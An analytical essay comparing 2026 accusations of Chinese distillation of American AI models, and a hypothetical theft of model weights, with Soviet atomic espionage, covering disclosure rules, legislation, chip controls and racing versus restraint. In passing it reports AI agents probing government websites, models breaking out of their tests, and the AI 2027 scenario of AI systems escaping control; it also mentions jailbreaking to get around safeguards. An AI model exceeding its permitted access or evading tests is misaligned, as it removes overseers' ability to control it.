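Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required publicly traded companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can delay the report for national security reasons. Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company were all publicly traded in the autumn of 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* described Anthropic as preparing to go public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed a European Union code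 of practice that commits them to report a serious security breach, including a loss of weights, to EU officials within five days. Officials in Brussels could therefore learn of a theft almost as soon as officials in Washington. California's 2025 law on frontier models also requires incident reports, but it covers a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury.

Even under these rules, the public might not learn who the thief was. Identifying a thief usually takes intelligence, and agencies protect their sources. MI5 sought a confession from Fuchs so that it would not have to reveal the Venona cables. Similarly, an agency that learned of stolen weights from inside the rival state could tell the developer where to look, wait for the company to find traces in its own records, and let the announcement rest on those.

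This would protect the source, but the public would then have to trust a company with its own interests. A theft embarrasses a developer and may frighten its customers, though a foreign threat also helps one that wants government protection or restrictions on cheaper competitors. Doubts about the Rosenberg case lasted for decades partly because officials could not cite their best evidence, and an accusation based on company records could meet the same skepticism.

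Diplomacy also affects the timing. Truman held back his announcement until Britain had devalued the pound. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. An administration that delays sanctions for that reason might also delay announcing a theft.

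### The distillation accusations of 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that Chinese developers were distilling their models on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, repeated the accusation in a White House memo on April 23. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) points out that this was weeks before Trump was due to visit Beijing. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a passage in which Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", which hide the user's identity, and of jailbreaking, which means prompting a model in ways that get around its safeguards.

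Kratsios named no Chinese model and accepted that distillation is often legitimate. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate their defenses and explore action against those responsible, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. In July, however, he accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Johnson (2026) in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

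The most detailed accusation came on September 8, in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarizes the advisory, which alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had taken billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies also alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models.

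According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies think the companies bought access through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid the companies' location, and spread their requests over pools of paid accounts. The signs the agencies told developers to look for, such as accounts that work around the clock or new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, all appear in the developers' own records. The agencies advised sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

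The method is cheap. A billion tokens would cost $125,000 even at the $125 per million that Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos, its most expensive model. The agencies argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained this way.

As evidence of espionage, the advisory was weakest on the link to the Chinese state. The agencies judged only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the practice, which CyberScoop describes as tacitly encouraged but not directed by China's leaders. Fuchs, by contrast, met Soviet intelligence officers and answered their questions.

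China replied the next day. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if it used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also called distillation a common practice that American companies use themselves. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance. China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026) reports that two days later the commerce ministry threatened measures under China's Counter-Espionage Law against American spying on Chinese companies, though it is unclear whether this was a response to the advisory.

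In March 1950, a week after Fuchs's trial, Tass declared that the Soviet government did not know him and that none of its agents had dealt with him. China could defend training models on other models' outputs because AI companies everywhere do it. It would have to deny a theft of weights outright, as Moscow denied its dealings with Fuchs, since nobody claims that copying a competitor's private files is normal business.

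### Khanna's letters and the public record on weights

On September 30 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of how the companies protected them. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with one click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (in French translation), there were few known cases of weight theft.

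Unlike the AEC in 1949, AI developers have no duty to keep Congress informed, so a member of the House's China committee had to write to five companies and ask them to volunteer what they knew.

The publicly known cases fall short of a state theft of a frontier model. In 2023 someone with research access leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta already shared with approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral acknowledged that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. The clearest espionage case involved methods rather than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied Google's confidential files on AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese start-ups.

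On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published a joint report that describes Beijing as using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. The theft described in the foreword is the harvesting of model outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published. The public record of Soviet atomic espionage was also incomplete, and left out Theodore Hall for decades.

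### What followed the accusations

The copying of American AI models drew a much smaller response than the events of 1949 and 1950 did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to share information on distillation in the spring of 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions. In a separate report that April, the House China committee wanted the Commerce Department to treat this kind of copying as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

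The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill without dissent. But *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes critics' objections to it. They say that its definition of theft relies heavily on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that vary and often change, and that its planned public list of offenders might rest on what AI companies disclose, without independent evidence. They would limit the offense to account fraud combined with systematic copying, and would require a published summary of the evidence for each accusation. These objections are reasonable, and they would apply even more strongly to an accusation of stealing weights, because its consequences would be more serious.

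In mid-November, the student opinion piece *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill and sanction the Chinese developers. Another bill, introduced on October 22, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards against distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that it went to committee.

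The strongest measures came in November, after a different revelation. News broke that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Since 2024, investigators had been examining whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China, which the company denies. The Commerce Department then began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to data centers anywhere that might rent computing power to Chinese companies. On November 23 it also put Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba on its Entity List, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. American companies need a license to sell controlled technology to firms on that list.

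Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the other departments had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list. Bessent had a motive to blame the Commerce Department, but Senator Pete Ricketts gave a similar account. If their account is true, November 2026 resembles October 1949, when news of the Soviet test helped push through an expansion of atomic production that the military had already prepared.

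Hardly anyone outside the government had expected a Soviet bomb as soon as 1949. The distillation accusations probably caused no comparable shock because they revealed no surprising new capability. Anyone could already use Kimi K3, and American officials remained confident. On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

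American developers were also asking for a slower pace. On September 12, four days after the advisory, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. By September 25 OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported, after its agents had probed government websites. Some of the physicists who would have built the Super had also wanted to hold back, but they feared what governments would do with the weapon, while the developers of 2026 worried that their own systems were getting out of control. If a theft of weights by a state had been revealed then, it would have given critics of the pause an obvious argument.

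### The fictional theft in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of how AI might develop over the following years, written by forecasters to make their expectations concrete. In the story, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is a model that the fictional American company OpenBrain uses to speed up its research. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, the company tells the White House, and officials immediately recognize that a state was responsible.

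The American government keeps its response secret. The president authorizes cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, which do little damage because China has isolated its main data center. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The public becomes alarmed only in October, when someone leaks a memo about a newer American model that its makers cannot trust. By then the Chinese are close enough behind that stopping development seems dangerous. In one ending, the Americans race on and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down and regain control.

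The story is useful as a picture of how fast the steps could follow each other, and of how a theft could make it harder to stop for safety. It is not evidence that any of this will happen. A story of this length also becomes less likely with every step it needs. If five steps each have a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about one in six.

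The early scenes are also unusually tidy. The developer discovers the theft almost immediately and nobody disputes who did it, whereas the FBI did not identify Fuchs until about five years after his wartime meetings. The value of the theft depends on Agent-2 being both unreleased and far ahead of anything the thief has, which is possible, but researchers in 2026 measured gaps of only a few months. Critics have focused mostly on the dates. A writer known as titotal argued in 2025 that the forecasting model behind them had little support, but the order of events would be much the same if everything happened ten years later.

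### A faster next model, and "The Manhattan Trap"

The table sets the four main answers to a revealed theft beside their nearest counterparts.

| Answer | Atomic counterpart | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A faster next model | The crash program of March 1950 | None; the developers were slowing down |
| Tighter security | Loyalty boards, clearances, the break with Britain | Shared defenses against distillation, proposed standards |
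| Chip controls | Buying up uranium ore | The November export rule |
| A negotiated pace | The Fermi–Rabi pledge, which nobody offered to Moscow | The American and Chinese dialogue on AI |

The atomic precedent gives some support to answering a theft by building the next model faster. The United States tested a true hydrogen bomb three years before the Soviet Union did, and Fuchs's papers on the Super did not let Moscow skip ahead. The case for speeding up looks stronger at first for weights, because a stolen model goes out of date. If the thief was seven months behind before the theft and the victim then works 1.5 times as fast, the victim regains its old lead in 7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7 months instead of seven.

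That calculation depends on the thief being unable to steal the next model too. Fuchs had left Los Alamos almost five years before Teller and Ulam found the design that worked, so he could not pass it to the Soviets. A developer that speeds up while the intruder is still in its network would be supplying the thief with better models. The crash program also had drawbacks that apply here. Officials started it partly because they overestimated Soviet progress, and Truman's announcement in January had probably already hurried the Soviet program. In 2026 some of the models themselves had broken out of their tests, so rushing would carry a risk that had no close equivalent in 1950.

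*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), written after a commission advising Congress called for an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, makes a broader case against racing. It argues that people who favor such a race usually assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that this assumption is itself a reason not to race. If it is true and rival governments know it, a government that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader first. The racers would also have less time to make sure they could control the system, and whoever controlled it at the end might be able to overrule their own country's democratic institutions.

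They describe the result as a trust dilemma. Let *R* be the value to a country if both sides hold back, *T* if it races alone, *P* if both race, and *S* if it holds back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma *T* is greater than *R*, so racing is better whatever the rival does. In a trust dilemma *R* is greater than *T*, and each side would hold back if it expected the other to. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

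*q* > (*P* − *S*) ÷ ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

With invented values of 4 for *R*, 3 for *T*, 2 for *P* and 1 for *S*, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. A revealed theft would lower most people's estimate of *q*, because a government that steals a model probably means to use it. Good monitoring would lower the required chance instead, because a country that could see cheating early and catch up would lose less by holding back alone. Raising *S* to 1.7 cuts the required chance to about 23 percent.

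The argument applies only to people who accept its assumptions. Someone who expects AI to matter gradually, as electricity did, would see no decisive advantage to fear or win. Someone who believes that the United States would win quickly and keep control of the system would put *T* above *R*, and so would see no trap. The assumption that governments are rational and well informed also looks doubtful after 1949, when the CIA's estimate of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb proved almost four years off and Strauss thought they might nearly have a hydrogen bomb. But mistakes like these could as easily start a war as prevent one. The postwar record is slight evidence against Katzke and Futerman, since the Soviet Union did not attack the United States to stop its bomb program, and the United States did not use its monopoly to end the Soviet one. However, the few bombs of those years fell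 far short of a decisive advantage.

### Tighter security

Prompt disclosure of a theft would help security more than any other response, because a thief of weights has to return for each new model, unlike Moscow, which stole a single bomb design. The atomic precedent supports tighter security, but it also shows how security measures can do harm. Codebreaking and confessions exposed the spies, not the loyalty boards or the registration law of 1950, which alienated many scientists and eventually deprived the country of Oppenheimer's advice. AI developers employ many people from abroad, including from China. A government that reacted to a theft by screening them for their origins or opinions would lose researchers to rivals and would still have to protect the servers. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Mythos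 5 and Fable 5 models immediately. The Commerce Department later lifted the order. CNA's report does not connect the order with any theft, but the order shows how quickly an administration can restrict access by nationality.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists three measures the agencies recommended in September: better detection, targeted changes to the models' responses, and shared intelligence. Only shared intelligence would help much against someone who broke into the servers to steal weights. Developers want legal protection for sharing it, since competitors who coordinate may break antitrust law. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting an antitrust exemption only to developers that regularly publish the weights of capable older models, after independent checks on their risks.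 That would give American users an alternative to Chinese models and make older weights less worth stealing.

### Chip controls

The nearest atomic counterpart to chip controls was the American and British purchase of high-grade uranium ore. The resulting ore shortage probably did slow the Soviet project, but Western analysts relied too heavily on it and predicted that the first Soviet test would come years later than it did. The precedent supports using controls to gain time, provided officials do not then assume the controls are working.

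No export rule could keep a determined state from getting the few dozen chips that a hacking unit would need to run a stolen model. Export controls would matter more if the thief wanted to serve millions of users or use what it had learned to train its own next model.

It is too early to judge the November 2026 rule. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a research group, thinks it closes an important route because Chinese developers have been renting chips abroad. He cites the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. He said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that everything would depend on enforcement. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, argued that listing Megaspeed would have essentially no effect on the company's purchases because the department had left out a clause covering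 chips made abroad. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

### A negotiated pace

The atomic precedent can neither support nor rule out a negotiated pace, because nobody proposed the Fermi–Rabi pledge to Stalin. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions.

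Training a model leaves no fallout for other countries to detect, so to verify a limit on training, governments would have to watch large data centers, count chips and perhaps inspect each other's records. They would have to agree to this in advance. A theft would complicate the agreement, because the thief could hold back its own training and still gain from the victim's model. It would do the most harm to a victim that had already paused, so a developer that wants to slow down needs good security first.

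Fuchs's arrest in 1950 stopped the talks on atomic partnership between the United States and Britain, although the two were allies and Britain had not sent him to spy. The talks of 2026 were between rivals, and the accusations did not stop them. Trump met Xi Jinping less than three weeks after the September advisory, and the two governments would set up a line of communication on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. They did not agree to limit training. Trump had been playing down the warnings about AI and stressing the competition with China, and a proven theft would have given him a stronger reason to do both.
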